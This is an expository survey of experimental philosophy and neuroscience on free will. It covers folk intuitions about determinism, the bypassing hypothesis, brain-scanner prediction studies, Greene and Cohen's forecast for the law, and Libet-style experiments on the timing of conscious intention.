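Nahmias has a different explanation for why students deny freedom in Universe A. He thinks many of them have misunderstood the scenario. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), he suggested that people fear determinism less than reductionism, the idea that a description of neurons or molecules could replace any talk of a person's reasons. He and Dylan Murray later developed this into the bypassing hypothesis. A student who reads that John's decision had to happen may imagine that John would have ended up with French fries whatever he thought or wanted, so his deliberation made no difference. Determinism does not imply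 this view, which is called fatalism.

Nahmias (2012), in *Free will and responsibility*, reports that people who interpret determinism as bypassing tend to deny freedom and responsibility, while others tend to accept both. Murray and Nahmias used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables operates through a third, and concluded that most people who understand determinism properly find it compatible with freedom.

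But the same pattern of answers would appear if people judged freedom first and bypassing second. A student might feel at once that nobody in Universe A is free, and then agree that decisions make no difference there, because a decision settled before John was born hardly seems to be his. Her answer about bypassing would then be a result of her incompatibilism, so it could not be used to explain that incompatibilism away. Mediation analysis cannot distinguish between these two accounts, because the researcher has to assume which judgement comes first.

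A better test would rule out the misreading and see whether people still deny freedom. The story of the twins comes close, since Fred deliberates and his beliefs and values cause him to keep the money. About three-quarters of the students called the twins free, as Nahmias would expect. But the story was about particular people, and people tend to give compatibilist answers to such stories anyway. The eight students who said that the twins were not free may have been incompatibilists who understood the story.

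Misunderstanding can also make people look like compatibilists. Most students thought Jeremy's supercomputer was impossible, some because of chaos or quantum theory. The researchers asked them to suspend disbelief, and excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they had noticed that Jeremy's world was deterministic. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that some of the excluded students were incompatibilists who were so sure Jeremy was free that they concluded his world could not be fully determined. Anyone who reasoned like this but passed the check would have counted as a compatibilist.

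The bypassing hypothesis helps explain why news about the brain alarms people, whether or not it is right about Universe A. Nahmias points out that nobody has a good theory of how conscious thoughts relate to brain activity. When people hear that the brain causes everything they do, they may conclude that their thoughts play no part in causing their actions. He predicts that a better theory would make the same news less threatening. This prediction is about how people react and doesn't settle whether brain activity bypasses their reasons.

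### How people define free will

Another approach is to ask people what they think free will is, without mentioning determinism. Monroe and Malle (2009), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked University of Oregon students to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave usable answers, 65 percent mentioned making a decision or choice, 33 percent doing what one wants, and 29 percent being free of internal or external constraints. Only one answer could be read as expressing a belief in uncaused causes. It described a decision "completely untouched by outside factors", which may just mean that nobody interferes with it.

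These answers fit the argument from silence well, but people often leave what they take for granted out of a definition. Someone asked to define a chess move would probably not mention that players take turns. Monroe and Malle acknowledge this problem. They also showed the students a claim, attributed to neuroscientists, that free will is a false impression, neural impulses cause all behaviour, and any feeling of control is an illusion. Of the 175 who responded, 49 percent rejected the claim, 26 percent accepted it and the rest wavered.

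Among the 94 who gave a counterargument, 55 percent insisted that people make choices, and 14 percent said that something else, such as the mind or the will, causes the neural impulses. One student wrote, "I make the impulses happen, they don't decide for me." Monroe and Malle found no evidence of a belief in a non-physical mind, but this remark is hard to understand unless the student thinks of herself as something apart from her neurons.

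The two researchers tentatively classify about two-thirds of the sample as compatibilists. Oddly, this group includes the students who accepted the neuroscientists' claim and so agreed that free will is a false impression. The claim also combines a point about neural impulses with the much more provocative point that control is an illusion, so a student who rejected it may have objected only to the second point.

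Monroe and Malle later worked with Kyle Dillon on an experiment that separated having a soul from being able to choose. According to Brown University (2014), 197 online volunteers read about wrongdoers who included a normal human, a man unable to use his thoughts to control his actions, and a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body. The volunteers generally said that the man without control had a soul but not free will, and that the cyborg had free will but not a soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most. A second experiment, with 124 people, gave similar results, even though 68 percent of them said they believed in souls. Whether a wrongdoer had a soul slightly affected their judgements of free will but did not affect how much they blamed him.

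Monroe concluded that "neuroscience is no threat at all to this concept of choice." His results support the weaker claim that physical explanation alone is no threat. The volunteers said that a man whose thoughts did not control his actions lacked free will. If brain research showed that everyone is in his position, then by the same standard nobody would have free will. So premise 3 fails for the volunteers' notion of free will, even though they had no theory of how a brain produces a choice.

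### Souls and conscious decisions

Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, describe the ordinary understanding of the mind as "theory-lite". Someone who says that John went to New York because he wanted to visit his sister believes that John has desires and that they affect where he goes. She can believe this without having an opinion about whether those desires are physical or whether anything determined them. Similarly, people who learn that a table is mostly empty space still call it solid. On this reading, most people would give up a belief about what underlies their choices much more readily than the belief that they make choices.

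Joshua Knobe attributes to people a "transcendence vision", in which the self stands outside all the states and processes of the mind and nothing causes its choices. *Moral Responsibility And The Self* discusses earlier work by Knobe and Nichols, who found that people have trouble holding someone responsible for behaviour described in terms of the standard model of cognitive science. Knobe and Nichols trace this to a deep feature of how people understand the self. If they are right, almost any mechanism for choice would conflict with the ordinary notion of freedom.

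Surveys seem to conflict on whether people think free will requires a soul. Nahmias and Thompson cite a sample of 330 Americans in which 82 percent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 percent agreed that people without souls would lack free will, and about a third were neutral. But in the survey by Wisniewski and colleagues, 77 percent of the Americans and 83 percent of the Singaporeans thought that free will requires an immaterial soul.

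What people think a soul does may reconcile these results. Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, report five experiments with 1,596 participants. Participants thought that someone without a soul had less free will, but only because they thought him less able to make conscious decisions. When the researchers controlled for this, having a soul had no significant effect. Many people may therefore say that free will needs a soul because they assume that the soul makes decisions. The cyborg case suggests that they would also accept a brain that makes them.

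Other survey answers also fit the theory-lite reading better than the transcendence vision, at least for most people. Nahmias and Thompson describe a survey in which Mele told people that scientists had proved everything to be physical, and that "minds" are really brains at work, and 73 percent still agreed that people could have free will. They were not simply attributing free will to everyone, since 79 percent denied it to people on a drug that made them comply with orders. Most of Nahmias and Thompson's own participants still believed in free will after reading about a brain scanner that predicts every decision.

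People ordinarily associate acting freely with consciousness. Benjamin Kozuch and Nichols found in 2011 that people expect to be aware of what moves them to act, and Shepherd found in 2015 that they tie freedom to conscious control. Lam and Yeung also describe an experiment in which Stillman and colleagues divided 99 undergraduates into groups and compared descriptions of actions the students had done of their own free will with descriptions of actions they had not done freely. The free actions tended to involve more conscious thought.

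Some evidence suggests that people do not think free will requires consciousness. Monroe and Malle interviewed 39 members of the public about what free will requires. Choice came up in 81 percent of the answers, a soul in 28 percent and consciousness in only 22 percent. If so few mentions of a soul show that people do not think free will needs one, the same reasoning applies to consciousness. The experiments by Vonasch and colleagues give a better reason to treat the two differently, because in them conscious decision-making accounted for the effect of the soul. But Lam and Yeung describe work in which Nahmias and colleagues found that an agent's capacity for conscious experience made no significant difference once they controlled for its capacity to feel emotions. People may be judging whether the agent can care about what happens, at least when they decide which beings could have free will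 at all.

None of these results shows when the awareness has to come. A driver who brakes for a dog may act before she has consciously decided to, and most people would probably still say that she braked freely. Nahmias notes that most philosophers would agree, as long as she can consciously consider her reasons and had some opportunity to do so at a relevant point. Surveys about a person's general ability to make conscious decisions cannot settle whether ordinary people require more than that. The answer matters a great deal for experiments that compare the start of brain activity with the moment of awareness.

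### What the ordinary notion entails

Taken together, the surveys suggest that a person who calls an act free is committed to these claims:

- The agent made a choice that reflected what he or she wanted, and nobody forced it.
- The agent's own thoughts and decisions made a difference to the act, so bypassing would mean that it was not free.
- The agent was able to make decisions consciously, although perhaps not immediately before every act.

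The same person does not appear to be committed to these:

- The agent has a non-physical soul, even if the person believes that everyone has one.
- Nothing caused the choice.
- The brain produces choices in any particular way, provided that the agent's thoughts still play their part.

It is unclear whether a free choice must be undetermined. People's answers depend on which question they are asked, and many accept definitions of free will that contradict each other.

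## How people respond to a scanner that predicts every choice

In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that brain research would gradually lead people to give up the ordinary notion of freedom. They thought the research would illustrate old arguments against that notion so vividly that even people with no patience for philosophy would accept them, and that this would not take a decisive new discovery.

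Greene and Cohen expected the criminal law to change as a result. Retributive punishment gives offenders what they deserve, which Greene and Cohen think makes sense only if people have free will. Consequentialist punishment aims to prevent future crimes, for example by deterring people or locking up dangerous offenders, and it doesn't depend on free will. Greene and Cohen favour consequentialist punishment, so they hope their forecast is right.

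### Mr Puppet

The "nothing" in Greene and Cohen's title, "For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything", refers to the law as written. Courts ask whether a defendant was able to act rationally, and brain research gives no sign that people in general lack this ability. The legal scholar Stephen Morse had already made this point, and Greene and Cohen accept it. But they suspect that most people care instead about whether the crime really came from the defendant or from his upbringing, genes or brain.

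Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, who has committed a murder during a drug deal. At the trial, a scientist testifies that he designed Mr Puppet to be a criminal. The scientist chose every gene in Mr Puppet's body, scripted every important event in his life, and even picked a mother who would let him cry for hours. The method works on 95 percent of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer and acted on his own beliefs and desires, so the law would hold him fully responsible. They expect most people to find that unfair, because forces beyond his control made him what he is.

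Greene and Cohen then ask how Mr Puppet, whose life followed somebody's plan, differs from anyone else. Nobody chooses their genes or early environment, yet these shape everyone's character. Greene and Cohen think the plan is irrelevant, since it only shows how powerful these forces are. They conclude that if Mr Puppet is not free, neither is anyone else.

The scientist's plan may matter more than they allow. Nahmias argues in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting* that when someone has enough knowledge and power to manipulate a person's decision, the manipulator's intention is the source of that decision. If Mr Puppet had turned out gentle at the age of ten, the scientist would presumably have changed the plan to make him violent. Ordinary genes and upbringing have no goal, so they would not correct for this. Someone could therefore consistently excuse Mr Puppet and blame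 an ordinary murderer. An incompatibilist will reply that the ordinary murderer had no say over what made him violent either, but this is the old argument for incompatibilism and does not depend on the Mr Puppet case.

Greene and Cohen describe the brain as a bottleneck, because genes, back pain and a grandmother's advice can affect what a person does only by affecting her brain. They imagine future scanners that show everything that happens there. A woman could watch a film of her brain activity as she chose between soup and salad, with the neurons that moved her toward soup in red and those that moved her toward salad in blue, and see the moment when the blue activity outweighed the red. Greene and Cohen think that jurors who had grown up with a scanner in every classroom would see no point in asking whether a man who had killed his wife in a jealous rage really deserved to be punished.

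### Abandoning a notion and refuting it

Greene and Cohen make one claim about what people will believe and another about what is true. They call the first an empirical prediction that may fail, and they admit that people's sense of free will may be too strong for anyone to argue them out of it. The second claim is that free will, as people ordinarily understand it, is an illusion. They argue that the past, the laws of nature and perhaps some chance events produce every action, and this argument doesn't depend on scanners.

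Evidence refutes a notion when it shows that something the notion entails is false, but people may go on believing it. Physics has refuted the idea that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving, but Greene and Cohen mention that people still expect it to. People can also abandon a notion that hasn't been refuted. Villagers might stop drinking from a safe well because of a rumour that someone had poisoned it.

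*Neuroscientific Challenges to Retributivism* (Pardo and Patterson, 2013) argues that people who gave up retribution because of neuroscience would be making a mistake like the villagers'. If neuroscience does change people's minds, Pardo and Patterson argue, it will do so by encouraging unwarranted inferences, which people ought to resist. Greene and Cohen would answer that the jurors' conclusion would be true even if pictures had persuaded them more than arguments had.

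Whether a film of the brain would be evidence against freedom depends on what it shows. Nahmias replaces the choice between soup and salad with one between two job offers. Much of the film would then show the person weighing the offers, for example by imagining the challenges of each job, and seeing this would give her no reason to think she lacked control. But if the film showed that the employer's tone of voice had influenced her more than anything she considered, Nahmias would call her decision unfree. Viewers might react to both films in the same way because both show neurons causing a decision, even though only the second is evidence against her freedom.

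### Jill's vote

In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris claimed that a machine that could report what people were about to think and do would show that their feeling of freedom is an illusion. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) tested how people react to the idea of such a machine. In the study's story, a woman named Jill agrees to wear a lightweight brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes, with 100 percent accuracy, before she is aware of deciding. On election day they predict that she will vote for Green for governor, and she does. She occasionally tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

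Nahmias and Thompson give figures for 122 students at Georgia State University who read one version of the story. Ninety-one percent agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90 percent agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 percent agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed, and about as many agreed that people would not truly deserve blame for bad actions. Most of the students did not dismiss the scanner as a fantasy, since 80 percent thought it could exist one day. (Real predictions are much less accurate.)

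In another version, the neuroscientists can also change Jill's decisions by altering her brain activity, without her noticing. Of the 166 people who read it, 80 percent said she lacked free will when the neuroscientists did this, and 74 percent said she was not responsible. When the neuroscientists could have changed a decision but did not, 74 percent said she made it freely, compared with 91 percent in the original version.

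This does not show what people would say about Mr Puppet, because the neuroscientists who change Jill's vote override her reasons, whereas Mr Puppet's designer gave him the reasons he acts on.

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter also tried one version of the story that emphasised that the mind is physical, and another that suggested it is not, in which mind readers made the predictions. Both produced a similar pattern of answers. People seem to care much more about whether somebody else controls Jill than about whether her mind is physical.

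These results are strong evidence against Harris's claim but weaker evidence against Greene and Cohen's forecast. Greene and Cohen say that neuroscience need not be able to predict every action. They expect people to change their minds, perhaps over a generation, after seeing the mechanism of choice in detail. The students had read only a few paragraphs, which described no mechanism.

Nahmias and Thompson describe an earlier experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran that suggests such detail could matter. Participants read about people whose actions were fully determined by earlier events. They were more likely to call these people free and responsible if the story described the immediate causes as thoughts, desires and plans rather than as chemical reactions and neural processes. So if everyone learned to describe choices in terms of neurons, they might become less willing to call them free,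 although the new vocabulary would not disprove free will.

### Did participants accept the prediction?

The results for Jill mean little if participants did not believe that the scanner was always right. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that many did not believe this. Readers fill in details that a story leaves out. If they already think of human choices as undetermined, they may read Jill's choice that way too, even where this contradicts the story, an effect that Rose and colleagues call intrusion.

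They gave the voting story to people online, and 94 percent of those who read the version without manipulation said that Jill's choice was free. In a later experiment, Jill presses a button with her left hand instead of voting, and 97 percent said that she chose freely. The researchers also asked whether she could have acted differently. These are the percentages who said yes, among participants who had called her free:

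| Could Jill have acted differently? | Vote | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| After the predictive brain activity occurred | 69% | 24% |
| When she became aware of what she was going to do | 81% | 51% |
| By changing her mind at that point | 84% | 62% |

Rose and colleagues treat a yes to any of these questions as a misreading of the story. If they are right, the voting results are very damaging, because most of the people who called Jill free had not accepted the prediction. But someone might think that Jill could have voted for another candidate while accepting that she was never going to, just as an honest cashier could steal from the till but certainly won't. The original story even says that Jill sometimes changes her mind at the last second, so it seems harsh to treat saying that she could have as a mistake.

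The button results also suggest that some participants understood "could" differently from the researchers. Sixty-two percent said that Jill could have changed her mind once she was aware of her decision, but only 24 percent said that she could have used her other hand after the brain activity. At least 38 percent must therefore have said yes to the first and no to the second. These answers seem inconsistent, because the brain activity came before the awareness, and Jill could hardly regain an option she had already lost. These participants may have been confused, or they may have meant only that Jill is the sort of person who can change her mind.

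A further experiment used a clearer question. Its 68 participants rated the statement that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. Agreement averaged 5.2 out of 7 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.1 when they manipulated it. This is the best evidence for intrusion, because it is hard to see how the scanner could always be right if the same brain activity could lead to either decision.

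Rose and colleagues also asked people to imagine that the universe was recreated just as it had been before Jill decided, and to estimate the chance that she would use her right hand this time. Sixty-nine percent gave an answer other than 0 or 100 percent, which suggests they thought the choice was undetermined. But 48 percent gave such an answer even when the scientists were going to interfere with her choice, so some people may have found the question confusing.

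People still judge prediction and manipulation differently. In the first experiment by Rose and colleagues, nearly everyone called Jill free when the scientists predicted her vote, but nobody did when they manipulated it. It is much less certain that most people would still call her free if they fully accepted that she could not have done anything else. Some apparently would, since about three-quarters of those who said she pressed the button freely also said she could not have used her other hand after the brain activity.

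In *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will* (2015), Nahmias accepted that some of his participants had probably rejected or ignored the terms of the story, but doubted that most had. He later wrote that testing this explanation would take more research.

Intrusion also affects how people read the story of Jeremy and the supercomputer. Thomas Nadelhoffer, who had helped run the original survey, returned to that story and a similar one with 1,296 participants. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of those who read about a particular act, such as the bank robbery, saw some chance that things would turn out differently. These participants were also more inclined to call the act free. The test is strict, because it counts even someone who put the chance at 1 percent. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat the students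 who called Jeremy free in the original survey as compatibilists.

Intrusion also counts against Greene and Cohen's forecast. Rose and colleagues compare intrusion with how people think about nature. Even professional scientists, when they have to answer quickly, sometimes agree with statements like "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life." Belief in undetermined choices might likewise persist even if we had a perfect science of the brain.

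Both Nahmias and Rose's group expect people to go on believing in freedom, contrary to Greene and Cohen's forecast. Nahmias expects this because he thinks the scanner does not contradict what people believe. Rose and colleagues think it does, so if they are right, a perfect scanner would refute the ordinary notion of freedom without persuading people to abandon it.

### Trivial choices and a fake mind-reading machine

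Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked more than 600 people how free various choices made by others seemed, without mentioning a scanner. In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, Buccella and Dominik report that people tend to see trivial choices, such as which sock to put on first, as no less free than important ones, such as where to spend a holiday. They think this conflicts with neuroscience, because the brain seems to handle the two kinds of choice differently. But people can consider both kinds free without believing that the brain produces them in the same way. The survey may help explain why experiments on button presses alarm people. Anyone who thinks pressing a button is as free as choosing a career will naturally assume that a discovery about button presses applies to free choices in general.

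Surveys about imaginary scanners also rely on people to predict how they would react to a real one, and people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Olson and Cyr (2022) avoided this problem by using techniques from stage magic to convince 59 participants that a sham machine could read their preferences and deep-seated attitudes. Their experiment was about attitudes to charity, but a similar trick could test whether people still feel free when a machine seems to predict their choices.

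### Telling people that free will is an illusion

Other researchers have tried to weaken people's belief in free will to see what happens. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that this made participants more likely to cheat and steal. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) describe later studies in which people whose belief had been challenged held others less responsible and supported lighter punishment for serious offences. The punishment results are what Greene and Cohen would expect.

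However, a large project in 2015 that tried to replicate 100 prominent psychology findings failed to reproduce the cheating result, and other attempts to replicate such effects have failed too. A later meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, which pooled many of these experiments, found that the manipulations weaken belief in free will somewhat but found little evidence that they affect behaviour.

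Greene and Cohen could point out that a few minutes in a laboratory are nothing like growing up with brain scanners. But the experiments do show that people can come to believe in free will a little less after only reading that scientists have disproved it, without seeing any evidence against it.

So far the courts have not changed the way Greene and Cohen hoped. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, a review subtitled "No Revolution Yet", finds the links between brain research and criminal responsibility far from convincing. It also denies that the law's idea of responsibility rests on free will. If that is correct, people could give up the idea of free will and still have grounds for holding offenders responsible.

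## Libet's experiment and the timing of awareness

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people become aware of wanting to move as early as the readiness potential begins. They ran this classic experiment with only a few college students.

### The clock and the wrist

Each student sat in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen. A spot of light moved around the edge like the second hand of a clock, but completed a circuit every 2.56 seconds. The student let it go round once and then, whenever she felt like it, flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand. In most sessions the experimenters also told her to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.

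A few seconds after each movement, the participant reported where the spot on the clock had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this time W. In separate series, she reported when she became aware of moving. In other series, she kept still and reported when she felt a faint electrical pulse on the back of her hand. The researchers knew when they had delivered each pulse, so they could check how accurately she read the clock.

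Sensors on her forearm detected the first activity in the muscles, which Libet and colleagues treated as the start of the movement. They averaged the EEG over each series of 40 movements. They recruited six students but could use little of the data from one of them, which left 37 series of movements from five people. The average times were:

| Event | Milliseconds before movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, some movements planned ahead (12 series) | 1,025 |
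| Readiness potential begins, no planning reported (20 series) | 535 |
| Readiness potential begins, no planning reported, late onset (5 series) | 270 |
| W | 204 |
| Awareness of actually moving | 86 |

In the 20 series in the second row, the readiness potential began about 340 milliseconds before W. In the five series with a late onset, the gap was only 87 milliseconds, although measuring the onset another way gave a gap of more than 300 milliseconds.

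An average gives only one onset time for 40 movements. If the activity began very early for a few movements, the average would start early even if the activity began later for most. Libet and colleagues replied that, when students had not planned ahead, the signal usually rose too abruptly for a few early onsets to explain. The average onset also came before the average W in all 37 series.

*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of later experiments and found largely the same order of events. But only six studies had measured the most important interval, from the start of the brain activity to W, and the combined estimate of it was very uncertain. By then, Libet's two main articles on the subject had more than 6,800 citations.

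### From the timing to "no free will"

*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* describes Libet's result as one of the main arguments that people still use against the freedom to choose. The full argument needs several steps, and each one depends on an assumption:

1. The readiness potential begins about half a second before a spontaneous movement. (This assumes that the start of the average shows when the activity began before individual movements.)
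2. When the readiness potential begins, the brain decides to move, and this decision starts the movement. (This assumes the early-decision account, the view that the brain has committed itself to moving by then.)
3. The person becomes aware of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. (This assumes that W is accurate and that the event people time is an intention.)
4. Causes come before their effects, so a conscious intention did not start the movement. (This assumes that no earlier conscious intention started it.)
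5. The same is true of everything people do. (This assumes that flicking a wrist for no reason is a fair sample of human action.)
6. A person acts freely only if a conscious intention starts the act. (This is an assumption about what freedom requires.)
7. Therefore, nobody acts freely.

Libet and colleagues accepted something close to the first four steps, but they did not conclude that nobody is free. They thought their result might extend to other spontaneous acts, but wrote that the evidence does not rule out conscious initiation when a person deliberates before acting.

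Step 6 also sets a stricter condition for freedom than surveys have shown the ordinary notion to include. A sceptic could drop the last three steps and claim only that Libet's students did not consciously start their movements. That would still be a surprising discovery, and it depends on steps 2, 3 and 4.

Step 2 depends on what generates the readiness potential, but W also provides some evidence about this step. If the start of the readiness potential were the decision that later becomes conscious, an earlier start should go with an earlier W. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 in an experiment where people chose which index finger to move. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the readiness potential tended to begin later when people reported an early W. The lateralised readiness potential, a component linked to preparing to move one particular hand, did begin earlier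 when W was early.

Haggard and Eimer suggested that the processes behind this second, lateralised signal might cause awareness. If so, the brain might select which hand to move before the person is aware of the choice, though later than Libet thought. But Braun and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller in which W came before the lateralised signal, so the order of the two events is in dispute.

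### Urges, intentions and decisions

The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that discussions of Libet fail to distinguish between several states of mind. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023), a review that Mele co-wrote, gives the example of Dr M., who wants to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. His wants leave open what he will do. When he decides on San Diego, he forms an intention, which settles the matter, and he starts making travel plans. On Mele's account, a decision is the act of forming an intention. An urge is a kind of wanting, and people often have urges that they intend not to act on.

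Libet's instructions did not distinguish between an urge, an intention and a decision. The researchers asked students to time their "wanting" to move, but also used all three of those terms for it, and the students usually described it as "wanting" or an "urge". So W, the time they reported, may be the time of an urge. The early part of the readiness potential may likewise reflect a growing urge, and the student may have formed an intention only afterwards. If so, her brain had not yet decided to move half a second before she did.

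Libet's students reported that they sometimes felt an urge to move and let it pass, so the label matters more than it would if every urge led to a movement.

Mele also distinguishes an intention to do something now from an intention to do it later. The students had consciously agreed to flick their wrists before any trial began. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) calls this a conditional intention, in which the participant resolves to move once certain conditions are met and thereby sets up the process that later produces the movement. For example, a passenger who has decided to get off the bus at the museum need not decide again when the museum comes into view. If the agreement helped cause the movements, step 4 fails, because a conscious intention came well before the readiness potential.

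The sceptic can still object that participants' agreement to take part left the exact moment of each movement open. The sceptic can also argue that the decision to take part might itself have begun unconsciously, since nobody recorded participants' brains while they were making it, but Libet's data provide no evidence for this.

### How accurate is W?

When Libet's students timed the pulses on their hands, their reports were on average 47 milliseconds too early. Subtracting this error puts W at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which lengthens the gap between the start of the readiness potential and W. But people who can time a pulse may not be able to time an urge, and Libet and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can check the reported time of an urge in the same way. The students also reported moving before their muscles became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that people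 might be noticing the command leaving the brain, not the movement itself.

Later experiments have produced very different values of W. Triggiani and colleagues list averages from 74 to about 355 milliseconds before the movement. Part of this spread comes from how researchers define the start of a movement, since a button registers a press about 60 milliseconds after the muscles become active. The wording of the instructions also makes a small difference. When experimenters asked about an "urge" rather than an "intention", the gap between W and the reported time of moving was 28 milliseconds longer.

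Practice has a larger effect on when people report their intentions. In 2018 Tomáš Dominik and colleagues repeated the whole of Libet's experiment but left out the training with pulses. Their average W was 105 milliseconds later than his, about 100 milliseconds before the movement. In other experiments that varied the order of the tasks, people who first practised timing their movements then placed their intentions clearly earlier than their movements, as Libet's students had, while people who started with intentions gave nearly the same time for both. Some researchers now include this practice in their experiments. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, had 78 participants practise timing the key press first, because earlier studies had found that this helps people tell the two events apart. The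 practice may help, but participants may also learn from it that the researchers expect two different answers.

Events after a movement can also change W. In a 2009 study by William Banks and Eve Isham, a beep followed each button press, and the later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, found a larger shift in a paralysed man whose hand closed when a computer detected his intention and stimulated his muscles. When the researchers switched off the stimulation and his hand stayed still, he reported that his intention came about 200 milliseconds earlier. He did these trials in separate blocks and may have come to expect his hand not to move, which could have changed the intention itself as well as the report. The beep result is harder to explain this way, and it suggests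 that people partly infer when they decided from what happened next.

Psychologists knew about problems with using clocks to time experiences long before Libet. Wilhelm Wundt used a similar device in the nineteenth century to study how people time sounds and other sensations. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, point out that participants in such experiments report a place on a dial rather than a time directly. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which makes their reports too late. The pointer's speed also matters. In one early study, reports were too early with slow pointers and too late with fast ones.

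Han and colleagues also object that the clock method treats mental events as instants that occur one after another. An intention might develop over several hundred milliseconds, alongside other processes. Two participants with the same experience could then report different times because one noted when the intention began and the other when it peaked.

These errors would have to be large for awareness to have come first. In the series without planning, W would usually need to be wrong by about a third of a second, and most of the known shifts are smaller, between 30 and 200 milliseconds. But the errors do undermine arguments that need W to be accurate to within a tenth of a second.

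Some movements may have no W. Three of the students in Libet's experiment said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had felt no urge beforehand. In a 1990 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, Keller and Heckhausen had people count down by threes from 3,521 and watched for small hand movements. Readiness potentials came before movements that people had not noticed making, but these potentials were smaller than the ones before conscious movements.

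### Interrupting people to ask

Another method replaces the clock with a tone, so participants do not have to remember the position of a moving spot. The researcher plays the tone at an unpredictable moment, and participants say whether they were already preparing to move. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett, who introduced the method, instead asked people to cancel the movement if they were already preparing it, and otherwise to ignore the tone. They used the tones that led to cancelled movements to work out when the intention began, usually one to two seconds before the movement. If that is right, people may be aware of intending to move as early as the readiness potential begins, or earlier.

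The estimate depends on people checking their own state instantly and without disturbing it. If checking takes 300 milliseconds, the estimate is 300 milliseconds too early. A tone might also prompt a new intention. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*, which generally favours the method, lists six ways it could go wrong. For example, the interruption might speed up the brain signals.

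Two later studies seemed to connect awareness with the readiness potential. In 2019 Elisabeth Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues interrupted people and asked whether they were preparing to move. A signal similar to the readiness potential appeared before the interruption when people said they were, but not when they said they weren't. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential in real time. People were more likely to report an intention to move if the computer interrupted them when it had detected the signal.

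Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that these results came from cases where people were about to move and could no longer stop. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had told participants to move at once if they were already preparing to move, so no one could tell whether a participant moved to answer or because they could no longer stop.

Gavenas and colleagues recruited 24 students and told them to press a space bar whenever they liked after waiting about three seconds. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to press. A press within 200 milliseconds of the tone counted as a failure to stop. The researchers left out four students who showed no visible readiness potential and analysed the other 20.

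After about 27 percent of the tones, students stopped and said they had been preparing to move. They stopped and said they had not been preparing after 40 percent, stopped but were unsure after 9 percent, and failed to stop after 24 percent. The brain signal in the quarter-second before the tone did not differ between the times they said they had been preparing and the times they said they had not. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A clear readiness potential came before the failures to stop, and when the researchers counted those failures as reports of preparing, they got the pattern that the 2019 study had found. Parés-Pujolràs's group had meanwhile changed its method so that people answered with the other hand, and it no longer found a link between the brain signal and the reports either.

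The students were probably not just guessing, because they said yes more often when the tone came late in a trial. Gavenas and colleagues compared several computer models and found that only one fitted their results. In that model, the answer depends on whether activity rises or falls during the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If the model is right, a student who says she was already preparing is partly reporting something that happened after the tone.

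This is good evidence that the early readiness potential is not an experience of preparing to move. It is weaker evidence about the last half-second before movement. Gavenas and colleagues argue that Schultze-Kraft's computer probably detected only the later part of the signal, since similar programs recognise a coming movement about 0.6 seconds ahead on average. But people can usually still stop at that stage, so failures to stop may not fully explain his result. The experiment also does not rule out an unconscious decision at the start of the readiness potential, because people would not report a decision they were unaware of.

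In the doctoral dissertation *From intention to action*, Jeay-Bizot (2026) used another method, timing intentions by how easily suggestion could change people's reports of them. The intentions appeared to begin closer to the start of the brain signals than clock reports suggest. Because the methods give such different results, the time at which an intention becomes conscious remains unknown.

### Recordings from paralysed people

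Electrodes inside the brain can show activity before a single movement, without averaging over many movements. Some paralysed people have these electrodes so that a computer can turn their intended movements into action. Two research groups have combined such recordings with Libet's clock.

Noel and colleagues studied a man with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last part of the cortex to handle a movement before the signal goes down the spinal cord. On average, neurons there began to fire faster 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention to move. The researchers put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way, so they conclude that the two times roughly coincide. An earlier study found activity in the areas in front of the motor cortex 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention.

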